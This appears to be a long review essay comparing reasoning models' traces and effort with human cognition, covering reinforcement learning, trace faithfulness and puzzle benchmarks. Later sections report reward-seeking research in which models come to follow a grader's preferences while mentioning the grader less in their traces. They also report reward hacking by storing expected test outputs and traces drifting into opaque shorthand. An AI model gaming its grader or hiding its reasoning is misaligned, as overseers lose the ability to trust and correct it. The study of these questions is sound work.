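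Hu and Wang tested GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B on arithmetic problems that differed slightly in difficulty. They compared subtraction with addition, sums that need a carry with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. They made each comparison with problems in digits and again with problems in words, for eight comparisons in total. People took longer on the harder version in all eight. Hu and Wang ran both models at three settings for reasoning effort, which gave 48 comparisons, and the harder version produced longer traces on average in 47 of them.

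The 48 comparisons are not fully independent. The effort setting made almost no difference to the length of the arithmetic traces, so the three settings nearly repeated the same test. Many of the differences were also small. Still, a carry affected the larger model and people in a similar way, which a crude habit of writing more wouldn't easily explain. For sums in digits, a carry made a statistically significant difference to both people's times and the length of the model's traces. For sums in words, its effect on people was not significant. Hu and Wang report that the larger model reproduced this contrast more faithfully than the smaller one.

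A longer trace for a carry doesn't mean that carrying is difficult for the network in the way it is for a pupil. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without any detectable carrying, but describing the school method takes more words when there is a one to carry. A model that learned this method from human text would write more on such sums even if its internal computation were equally easy with or without a carry. Imitation probably isn't the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues found that the match with human times weakened under distillation.

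Hu and Wang also used the effort settings to test the match on six of the original seven tasks. The correlation between task averages stayed at about 0.89 on low, medium and high effort. They conclude that training determines how a model divides its effort among problems, while the setting only caps the length of its traces. But the setting changed the traces so little that there was little reason to expect the correlation to change. This small effect may also explain part of Vankov and colleagues' result. A setting that barely affects the trace can't be expected to affect accuracy, so removing the trace altogether was the stronger test.

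Another objection to the original study is that a model may recognise hard problems by their form. A syllogism with "some" and "not" tends to be harder than one with only "all", so a model could learn to write more when it sees those words. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using abduction, choosing the best explanation for some facts. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but no logical form marks the problem as easy or hard.

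Arthur collected answers to 160 such problems from 120 people. Longer problems took longer to read, so he removed the effect of length before comparing people's times with the models' traces. The remaining correlation was 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.33 for R1 and 0.23 for Qwen3-32B. It was positive and statistically significant for all seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, a comparison model without reasoning training, had a correlation of 0.20. R1's lead over it could have been due to chance, so the study doesn't show that reasoning training produced the correlation.

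The correlations rose when Arthur ran three of the models many times and averaged the lengths of their traces. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55, though R1's smaller rise was not significant. Arthur suggests that exploring several lines of reasoning brings models closer to people. A simpler possibility is that averaging evens out accidental detours in individual traces. The human times were already averages over about 30 people per problem.

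Models did not consistently match people on a task with made-up words. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which Italian speakers judged by intuition which words were closest in meaning. In one, for example, they saw the real word *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose between the made-up words *enfi* and *mavinchi*. People tended to prefer words whose letter patterns resembled those of related real words, and when the researchers split the participants into two groups, both found much the same items clear or confusing.

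The two reasoning models, R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, did not consistently write more on the items that people found harder. In the experiment with a real word and two invented ones, the models did not match individual people's choices significantly more often than chance. A much simpler program that represents words by their letter sequences matched people's choices 66 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the way words are split into tokens may be part of the reason. GPT-4o receives the invented word *mesetta* as "mes" and "etta", and the second piece is a real Italian suffix. But it receives *silargloipe* as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which may hide the patterns an Italian reader would notice. If the earlier matches came from the demands of the problems, a failure like this would be expected, because the difficulty here depends on how people take in words. However, the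 task asked for quick intuition, and people often disagreed about the answers, so it is a poor test of whether the match extends to other kinds of deliberate reasoning.

### Shared mistakes

In Arthur's experiment, people and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5 percent of the time on problems that R1 solved, but 47.8 percent of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence against memorisation, since models that had memorised the answers should have been nearly perfect. The overlap is weaker evidence of shared reasoning. When people choosing between two options are right about half the time, the problem may not have a clear answer, and a person and a model could then both disagree with the official answer even if they reason very differently.

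Logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because their answers are either right or wrong. People often accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, such as "flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers." *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) found a similar tendency in most of the models it tested. Models could learn this tendency from text written by people, where true conclusions are common and invalid arguments for them often go uncorrected.

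But the same study found that models resembled people less on the Wason selection task. In the usual version, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, but many people choose the vowel and the even number. Large models generally did better than people and made somewhat different mistakes. The people clicked on cards one at a time and could reconsider, whereas the models had to give both choices in text, which may explain some of the difference.

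In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026), 19 percent of people's answers to a modified Wason task in English were correct, compared with 85 percent for ChatGPT, 98 percent for Claude and 100 percent for Gemini. In Russian, ChatGPT scored 45 percent, slightly below the people who took the test. The models were probably trained on many explanations of this famous puzzle, so the English scores don't show how they reached their answers. The scores do show that a system can behave less like people because it reasons better than they do on a task, which is why Turing's machine had to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass as human.

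### Drawing conclusions and gathering evidence

In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026), Gonçalo Guiomar, Elia Torre and colleagues separated two skills that most tests combine. Their game has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some buttons are temporarily unavailable, and then guesses which one favours red.

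An ideal player would use Bayes' rule to update the probability for each button. All four start at 0.25. If button A shows red, the probability that it is the biased one becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375

A second red from A raises this to 0.52. If the third press shows green, it falls to 0.18, below its starting value, because the biased button rarely shows green. A player who counted only reds would be too confident in A.

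The researchers measured how well players used their evidence by comparing their win rate with that of an ideal judge who saw the same presses. To measure how well players gathered evidence, they compared the ideal judge with a program that also chose its presses almost optimally. Suppose a player wins 50 percent of games, an ideal judge with the same evidence would win 60 percent, and the program wins 75 percent. The player then loses 10 percentage points by judging the evidence badly and 15 by choosing uninformative buttons.

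People won about 61 percent of games on average, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Longer reasoning traces mainly improved the models' final judgement, and the best reasoning models used evidence as well as people did, and sometimes better. Longer traces improved the models' choice of buttons only modestly, and the most skilled quarter of the human players remained much better at choosing them. The models sometimes chose unavailable buttons, which people couldn't do on their screens. This may have made gathering evidence harder for the models, although the researchers found no significant link between invalid choices and overall performance.

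To compare the players' strategies, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to their choices. Four numbers described how each player's memory, strategy, biases and response to unavailable buttons differed from the ideal. With longer traces, the language models' beliefs changed during a game in a way that the researchers call strikingly human-like. The researchers inferred these beliefs only from the buttons that players chose. Two players could also have similar numbers despite using different internal methods, if both were approaching the ideal calculation.

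### Brain activity during games

Researchers can use brain scans to compare people and models without relying only on their choices. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used scans taken while 32 people learned simple video games. The players saw coloured squares on a grid and had to discover which were dangerous, useful or part of the goal. Eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families played the same games through text descriptions.

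The best reasoning models needed about as many moves as people did to win a level for the first time. Two game-playing programs trained from scratch by reinforcement learning needed far more experience, so rewards alone did not produce human-like learning here. Botos and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the broad knowledge that reasoning models, much like people, bring to a new game. But this comparison covers only levels that a player eventually won. People solved 75 percent of levels, while the models solved between 11 and 65 percent.

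To compare the models with people's brains, the researchers showed the models descriptions of what each person had seen while playing. They recorded the models' internal activity just before any output and used it to predict blood-oxygen signals, which indicate brain activity. The reasoning models predicted these signals roughly ten times better than the programs trained from scratch. The strongest correlations, in the visual areas, were still only 0.07 to 0.10, so they explained at most about 1 percent of the variation in the signal there. Such low figures are common in this type of research because brain scans are noisy.

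Botos and colleagues then tested what produced the predictions. Cutting the models' record of earlier events to a tenth of its length or giving them more information about how such games work made little difference. The researchers conclude that models and brains represent the current state of the game in partly similar ways, and that the scans don't show a match in learning or planning. This conclusion is narrower than the claim in their abstract, where they call the models compelling accounts of human learning and decision-making. The models had written no reasoning when the researchers recorded their activity, so the result isn't evidence that a reasoning trace resembles what the player was thinking.

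A prediction can also succeed for the wrong reason. Vankov and colleagues cite an earlier score of how closely artificial networks match the brain's object-recognition system. When researchers altered the pictures, they found that much of the score came from the backgrounds rather than the objects. The models in the game study may likewise have captured how busy the screen was, as well as what the player understood about it. Scrambling the order of the models' activity within each game did weaken the predictions substantially, so they depended on what was happening moment by moment.

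### Giving up and carrying on

People and models resemble each other most in which problems they find hard, and much less in what they do once a problem has proved hard. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, showed this by reanalysing data from de Varda and colleagues' study. The correlation between people's times and trace lengths can't distinguish a solver who keeps working until the answer is right from one who keeps going after losing the thread. Wang therefore compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, using the equation

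log t = α + βc + β′(c × m) + δ + γ + ε

Here t is the person's time or the length of the model's trace, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The terms δ and γ allow for differences between solvers and between problems, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If β is positive, people spend longer on attempts they get right. β′ is the difference between models and people in this respect.

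On ARC puzzles, β′ was −0.66, so the ratio of the length of right attempts to that of wrong ones was about half as large for models as for people (e⁻⁰·⁶⁶ ≈ 0.52). The table gives Wang's estimates for each group as percentages.

| Problems | People's right attempts, compared with wrong ones | Models' right attempts, compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
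| Everyday physical and social situations | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relations, people and models analysed separately | 52% longer | 36% longer |
| Relations, analysed together on shared problems | 60% longer | 39% shorter |

Relational reasoning is the exception. When Wang analysed people and models separately, correct attempts were longer than incorrect ones for both. The result for models reversed in the joint analysis, which estimated each problem's difficulty mostly from the much larger human sample. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on these problems, so neither result for the models is reliable.

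Records of people's moves on the ARC puzzles help explain the human pattern. People made a median of 16 changes to the grid in the quickest quarter of wrong attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. Some apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. The models' wrong traces contained more expressions of doubt than their correct ones on ARC puzzles and more repetition on relational puzzles, even after Wang adjusted for the wrong traces' greater length.

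An important weakness of the comparison is that each model attempted each problem only once, so the estimates for models compare different models on the same problem, not repeated attempts by one model. The human data also don't identify individuals, and careful people may both take longer and get more right. The models failed most of the ARC puzzles (R1 solved 61 of the 298 that Wang could score), and a stronger model might not wander in the same way.

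Botos and colleagues also found that people and models differed in how they used what they had learned. After winning a level once, people won it again in a median of 32 moves, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had described a shorter one in their traces. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did it, so this difference may not last.

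Wang explains persistence as a judgement about whether more work is worthwhile. The net value of another step is

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] − κ

where V(sₜ) is how good it would be to stop now with the best answer available, V(sₜ₊₁) is the same after one more step, E means the expected value, and κ is the cost of taking the step. A solver should continue while the result is positive. A person who expects little progress may stop because time and effort are costly. A model may continue because it overestimates its chances, or because another step costs it almost nothing.

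The training method makes the second possibility plausible, since GRPO doesn't penalize extra tokens and the version that Samineni and colleagues studied penalizes wrong responses less when they are long. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3, Wang's comparison model without a separate reasoning trace, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong.

Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem repeatedly, with a randomly chosen token limit each time. If the model's chance of success keeps rising with the limit, long failures may be worth accepting for the additional right answers. If its chance of success levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra writing is no longer helping.

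## What reinforcement learning does to the resemblance

Most comparisons between people and models use only fully trained models, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning made those models more like people. Training could also move a model's behaviour and its reasoning traces in opposite directions. For example, a model might learn to put more effort into the same problems as people do, while writing text that people find harder to follow.

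### Effort learned from rewards and from imitation

The evidence that models become more like people mainly concerns behaviour. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared how 14 models divided their effort among problems. They wanted to know which of the two Chinese sayings in the title fits distillation: one is about someone who tried to copy the way people walked in Handan and forgot how to walk normally, and the other is about a dye that is bluer than the indigo plant it comes from.

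Hu and colleagues studied R1, DeepSeek-V3, six "students" distilled from R1's traces, and six instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) that matched the students in family and size. They used six of the seven tasks from de Varda and colleagues' study, leaving out the ARC puzzles because they considered them visual. Within each task, they correlated the log of each trace's length with the log of people's response time on the same problem.

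The students' average correlation was 0.34, lower than both R1's 0.64 and the instruction-tuned models' 0.53. Their traces were about as long as R1's overall, but they were long on different problems. The students were more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, at 90 percent compared with 86. Imitating R1 therefore seems to have made them better at the problems but less human-like in how they divided their effort.

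Hu and colleagues attribute this to a fixed multiplier. They estimate that the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per right answer as the instruction-tuned models, regardless of problem difficulty. That can't be the whole explanation, because making every trace exactly 2.44 times as long would raise the logarithm of every length by the same amount and leave the correlation unchanged. Something must also have changed which problems got the longest traces.

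The study is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning produced the match. R1 was the only example of this training in the comparison, and it scored only slightly above DeepSeek-V3's 0.56. Arthur's study of everyday explanations found no reliable difference between the two models. Hu and Wang describe human-like effort as a "training-time achievement", but they tested only finished models, not versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

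### Traces that drift from ordinary language

Traces can move away from human writing even as scores rise. In the 2025 *Nature* version of its R1 report, DeepSeek says that R1-Zero often mixed languages, such as English and Chinese, within a single trace. The base model had learned both, and rewarding the final answer did not discourage mixing them.

When it trained R1, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

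words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace of 200 words with 150 in the target language would score 0.75. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because it made the traces easier to read. The small drop suggests that mixing languages was at most slightly useful to the model. Mixing makes the trace less like most published text, but it doesn't make the underlying computation less human, since bilingual people also switch languages in mid-sentence.

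The models' vocabulary has changed in stranger ways. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has read many raw traces through its work with OpenAI. He said on the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, as summarised by Techno 之王 (2026) in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"), that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became far more common during training than they are in ordinary English. Schoen estimated that they had roughly their usual meaning a third of the time, and he couldn't tell what they meant the rest of the time. In one trace, the model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then carried on solving it.

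Some of the words may have a consistent use. Schoen thought "craft" often marked the move from private reasoning to the reply, as in "let's craft message to final". He compared the shorthand to notes people type to themselves on their phones, and suggested that it developed because nothing in training required standard English in the traces.

This comparison makes the traces sound more human than a textbook solution, and in one way they may be, because people's private notes are also hard for others to read. But people can usually explain their own abbreviations, while a model asked in a chat why it kept writing "illusions" will, according to the article, deny having used the word. Schoen's figure of one third is also an impression from reading rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show whether the other two thirds carried information in a private code or did nothing.

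The summaries that companies show to users can hide such changes. In another study described in the article, researchers extracted raw traces from several leading models and compared them with their summaries. One raw trace contained a human-sounding complaint that the task was annoying, which was replaced in the summary with a more polite description of the task as an exciting challenge.

### Steps that outlive their use

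Reinforcement learning can also preserve human-sounding text that the model no longer needs. Researchers call this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with vestigial body parts such as the remains of hind legs in whales.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward for the outcome is zero at every token except the last. As a result, GRPO credits useful and idle tokens alike.

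Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the problem about Jeff and Brad. Five of them include the line "five shares of 20", and four of those are right. Only one of the five attempts without the line is right. Half of the ten attempts succeed, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The attempts with the line have a total advantage of 4 − 1 = +3, and those without it have 1 − 4 = −3, so training makes the line more common. If the same five attempts also began with "Let me picture the two of them", that sentence would get +3 too, even though it didn't help produce the right answers.

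Over many problems, the credit for the idle sentence should average out, while the useful line keeps its credit as long as it helps. But the same updates also strengthen the answer "80", and the network may eventually learn to produce it directly from the question. Suppose the model now writes the line in nine attempts out of ten and gets all ten right. All ten attempts get the same reward, so GRPO changes nothing, and the model keeps writing the line even though deleting it would no longer change the answer.

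A small length penalty would change this. If writing the line reduced the reward from 1 to 0.98, the mean of the ten rewards would be 0.982 and their standard deviation 0.006. The nine attempts with the line would each have an advantage of about −0.33, and the one without it would have +3. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny penalty has a strong effect when all the answers are right. However, the penalty would also favour abbreviations over plain sentences, so a trace with fewer idle steps might be harder to read.

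This mechanism complicates Hu and colleagues' explanation for their results. They argue that imitation gives equal weight to filler and crucial steps, whereas under reinforcement learning a long trace survives only if it helped the model reach the answer. But GRPO also gives filler and crucial steps equal weight, and a long trace can survive simply because nothing selects against it. Reinforcement learning does let the model learn from its own attempts, which may fit its strengths and weaknesses better than R1's attempts do.

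Vestigial reasoning would also explain the plateau Chen and colleagues found in how often models mention hints. Writing about a hint may help a model use it at first, but once the network can use the hint without writing about it, mentioning it brings no extra reward. Similarly, a sentence that makes the model seem to think like a person, such as "let me check that", may survive from the base model because it no longer affects the answer.

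### Faithfulness before and after training

A widely repeated claim is that reinforcement learning from checked answers reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points. The figure comes from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which tested models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, programming and law. Basu and Chakraborty cite the figure as a reason to change how developers train models.

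The researchers planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue. In the problem about Jeff and Brad, the argument might be that Brad gets a quarter of the money, so Jeff gets 75 dollars. A model must meet two conditions to pass. First, both with and without the planted argument, its trace and answer must agree, or it must explain any difference. Second, the planted argument must change the conclusion of either the trace or the answer. A model that follows the argument and answers 75 passes. It fails if it continues from the argument but then corrects the answer to 80 without explanation.

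The researchers compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. "Supervised training" here means training on example responses.

| Version | MiMo-7B, share passing | Olmo-3-7B, share passing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| After supervised training | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| After supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |
| After reinforcement learning alone | 58.7% | not tested |

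The claim comes from the falls of 13.7 and 10.5 points between the second and third rows. But in the last row, reinforcement learning applied directly to the MiMo base model made almost no difference. That version passed 33.5 percent of the time on mathematics problems, compared with 7.1 percent for the version that had supervised training first, although the two were not scored on exactly the same problems. The loss may depend on combining supervised training with reinforcement learning, but two small models are too few to tell.

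The test also counts some sensible behaviour as unfaithful. A model that points out the planted mistake and returns to 80 meets the first condition but fails the second, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Part of the drop could therefore come from models becoming harder to mislead. This is probably not the main cause, because most failures across the 12 finished models that Han, Lee and Do tested were unexplained changes of position after the planted argument. Such inconsistencies were much rarer when the models wrote their traces undisturbed.

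Basu and Chakraborty's results seem to show the opposite. In their sentence-deletion test on school word problems, the models they describe as trained by reinforcement learning changed their answers most often. Two of these, listed as R1 with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did so more than 90 percent of the time. But those sizes match models distilled from R1, so the result probably reflects imitation of R1 rather than reinforcement learning. They also class Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained by reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that they inferred this from its behaviour, so the classification can't support the claim that training explains the behaviour.

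The clearest comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning is in *Of Chains and Gains*, where Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to describe an image and then rate its quality. They rewarded the models for giving scores close to people's average ratings or for putting images in the same order as those ratings did. The table shows how well the 7-billion-parameter models' ratings matched people's ranking of a set of artificially damaged images, where 1 would be a perfect match.

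| Model giving the rating | With its own trace | With its trace for a different image | With a trace for the same image from the other kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.88 or 0.86 |
| Rewarded for similar scores | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Rewarded for the same order | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

In the last column, the untrained model reads the trained models' traces, and the trained models read the untrained model's. The untrained model became much better at rating images when it read either trained model's traces, so training had made the traces more informative. But the trained models rated images almost as well with the untrained model's traces as with their own, and only slightly worse even when the trace described the wrong image. They had learned to judge the image itself and rely less on the trace.

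In this experiment, the model's ratings became more like people's but depended less on its written reasoning trace. The effect was weaker in a larger model with 32 billion parameters, where a trace about the wrong image still lowered the match from 0.82 to 0.39. People can also judge image quality at a glance, so a model may need its trace less for this task than for a long calculation.

When the researchers replaced the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's trace with meaningless filler, its ratings got slightly better. The model therefore didn't need a trace, even though it followed a misleading one almost completely. "Dependence" on a trace can mean being influenced by it without needing it. Training mostly removed the tendency to be misled, which many people would count as an improvement in reasoning even though it weakens the link between the text and the answer.

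The same study shows that models can agree with people for irrelevant reasons. When the researchers added text to the training images, and that text correlated with people's ratings, the models learned to use it even if it had nothing to do with quality. Agreement with people rose without the models judging the images any better.

### Training a model to depend on its trace

If rewarding answers doesn't keep a trace connected to the computation, developers could try to train for the connection directly. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) frame the problem in terms of two routes information can take from the question to the answer, either through the trace or directly. Their methods keep the reward the same but change how the network learns from it.

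In the simplest method, the answer tokens can't draw directly on the question while the program calculates an update. In the Jeff and Brad problem, the network would have to learn to produce "80" from the "20 × 4" in its trace, not from the 100 dollars in the question. The restriction is lifted when the model writes its next attempts, so the answer tokens can again draw on everything before them. A less strict version lets the network use the direct route from question to answer in its calculations, but the update doesn't strengthen that route.

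Jia and colleagues tested these methods on arithmetic with hints, program repair and competition mathematics. In the arithmetic task, each problem came with a guess from a Stanford professor that was right three quarters of the time, so a model could earn reward by copying it. In the programming task, a model could pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table while describing a real repair. The researchers report that their methods made these shortcuts easier to see in the traces and, in some settings, made the models less likely to follow wrong hints.

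Before training anything, Jia and colleagues checked their measures of success on two existing models. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 89 percent of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter student of R1 did so 54 percent of the time. One measure of how much a model needs its trace ranked the two models in the wrong order, so the researchers relied mainly on other measures, including one that estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text.

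These update rules don't require the trace to stay in ordinary language. If a model wrote "marinade" to mean 20 and always read it back correctly, information would still flow through the trace. One of the evaluation measures guards against this because it tests whether a separate model can predict the answer from the trace alone, but it is used to evaluate the finished model, not to train it.

Basu and Chakraborty propose a more direct reward. Their program removes a random step from a trace and rewards the model if the answer changes. In a small trial with 200 problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method produced a higher average reward than training on correct answers alone. They didn't report whether the trained model relied more on its steps. A model could also earn this reward by learning to fail whenever a step is missing, which would make it depend more on its trace but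 behave less like a person.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model that gets better at earning reward may have learned to solve problems, or to work out what its grader prefers and supply it. The two usually lead to the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart.

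The researchers give the example of for-loops and list comprehensions, two ways to write the same instruction in a program. If they convince a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions and it starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users would like them. The researchers therefore taught models that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, by training the models further on invented documents that described these preferences.

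The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. According to Techno 之王's account of Schoen's interview, the models' behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the grader's preferences, but hardly responded to changes in what OpenAI or the users wanted. Schoen also reported that models discussed the grader a lot in their traces early in training and much less later, even as their behaviour followed its preferences more closely.

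In those last two trends together, traces and behaviour again diverge. A model could have learned to hide its concern with the grader. It could also have turned an explicit line of thought into a habit, as a driver stops thinking about when to change gear. The second case would be the reverse of vestigial reasoning, since the text disappears while the tendency it described remains. Neither explanation requires the model to have become less like a person. Students who learn what an examiner rewards also stop spelling it out, and they may deny that it influences them.

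The finding matters more for what we can infer from a human-sounding trace. If only the answer earns reward, a reward-seeking model has no incentive to make its trace sound human. If the grader also reads the trace, appearing to think carefully may become another way to earn reward. The experiment doesn't show which case applies to released models, whose training includes steps that this run left out.

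The effect may also be limited to certain models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it is weak evidence against the original result, but it does suggest that training on checked answers doesn't always produce a preference for the grader.

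### Which habits spread

One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It breaks down a change in how often a trait appears into the separate pressures that caused it. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

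A simplified calculation makes the prediction plausible. Suppose training strengthens successful responses 10,000 times, spread evenly across the kinds of task. If there are ten kinds, a trick that works for only one of them is strengthened about 1,000 times. If there are 1,000 kinds, it is strengthened about ten times. A habit that helps with every task can be strengthened all 10,000 times in both cases. More variety therefore reduces how often training strengthens narrow tricks without reducing how often it can strengthen a general habit.

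Working out what the grader wants is a general habit of this kind, and so are checking a result, breaking a problem into parts and giving up an approach that isn't working. The last three helped Llama learn Countdown in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, broad training could make a model's behaviour more human-like in these three respects while also making it more likely to pursue a high score. The framework describes how often a trait appears, so it doesn't establish whether a model that checks its results more often uses the same procedure as a person, or whether the check in its trace is the one that affects the answer.

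The starting point still matters. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that describes a simpler mathematical model, finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in how common it is at the start multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. In this toy model, at least, a way of reasoning that people rarely write down could still become the usual one after enough varied training.

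## When a hidden difference matters

If training can make an unusual way of reasoning the usual one, a model's answers may keep improving while its reasoning becomes less like a person's. This matters when people can't check an answer, because they have to rely on the process that produced it. It matters less when they want something they can check, such as a proof, because they can ignore how the model found it.

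### Answers that people can check

Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they are the factors of 8,633, and it makes no difference whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. Bubeck similarly told Quanta Magazine that he wants models to solve problems that matter and speed up science, and that he thinks discussing what they can do is more productive than explaining their successes away.

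Melanie Mitchell offered AlphaFold as a comparison. This Google program predicts protein shapes from complicated statistical associations that nobody understands, and it writes no reasoning trace. Biologists can still use it because they can compare a predicted shape with one measured in a laboratory.

Mathematics allows stricter checks. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus checks its proofs with Lean. Once Lean accepts a proof, doubts about the model's trace are no reason to doubt the theorem. Mathematicians can also check a proof written in ordinary mathematical language, such as the solution to the unit distance problem, without knowing what happened inside the model.

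Kambhampati and colleagues disagree with Bubeck about whether models reason like people, but they reach much the same practical conclusion. They think users should trust a solution because they have checked it, either themselves or with a program written for that kind of problem, and never because they have read the trace.

However, a check covers only what it tests. A program can pass its tests by looking up stored answers, and Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reasons so that people can also trust them where no such check exists. Reinforcement learning from checked answers is limited in the same way, because a high reward shows that a model's method works on the training problems but not how far it works beyond them.

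### Puzzles that get longer

The best-known evidence that models' methods don't extend far comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested early reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. A patient person who understood the method for five disks could use it for eight.

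Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks but began to fail at around eight. On all four puzzles, the accuracy of every reasoning model in the study fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter traces, although they were well under the length limit. Putting the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help.

In another puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If that is right, success depended more on familiarity than on the length of the solution.

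Critics found faults in the tests. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that the river puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had lost marks on impossible puzzles. This criticism doesn't affect the result for three pairs, because that puzzle can be solved.

Lawsen also argued that the models hit limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks would need more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,550, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded.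 However, he ran only a few trials, and the models may have memorized the program, which is a standard example in programming courses.

A simpler explanation is that small mistakes add up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, note that a solver who gets each move right with probability p completes m moves without a mistake with probability

pᵐ

At 99 percent accuracy per move, a solver would finish the 31 moves for five disks 73 percent of the time and the 255 moves for eight disks only 8 percent of the time. A steep fall in accuracy could therefore come from a steady rate of slips, with no change in how the model reasons. People copying out 255 moves would slip too, but the study had no human participants. Slips can't easily explain why the same model managed 31 moves in the disk puzzle but failed at 11 in the river puzzle. That could be because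 the disk puzzle was more familiar or because the river puzzle requires more search.

Khan and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o4-mini the river puzzle with and without the ability to run programs. Without it, the model failed with five pairs and sometimes declared the puzzle logically impossible. When it could run programs, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it found this out by simulating the plan and switched to another. Because the model could check its answers by simulation, it no longer needed a reliable process for reaching them.

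All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the fault. He offered no test results in the interview and said it would be interesting to repeat the experiments. Kambhampati accepts that newer models can follow steps for longer, though unevenly. He doubts that most of them have learned the general procedure. A longer run of correct moves would fit either view, so it would be more useful to test whether a model that can solve a puzzle at one size fails unexpectedly at another.

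### Right answers from unintended rules

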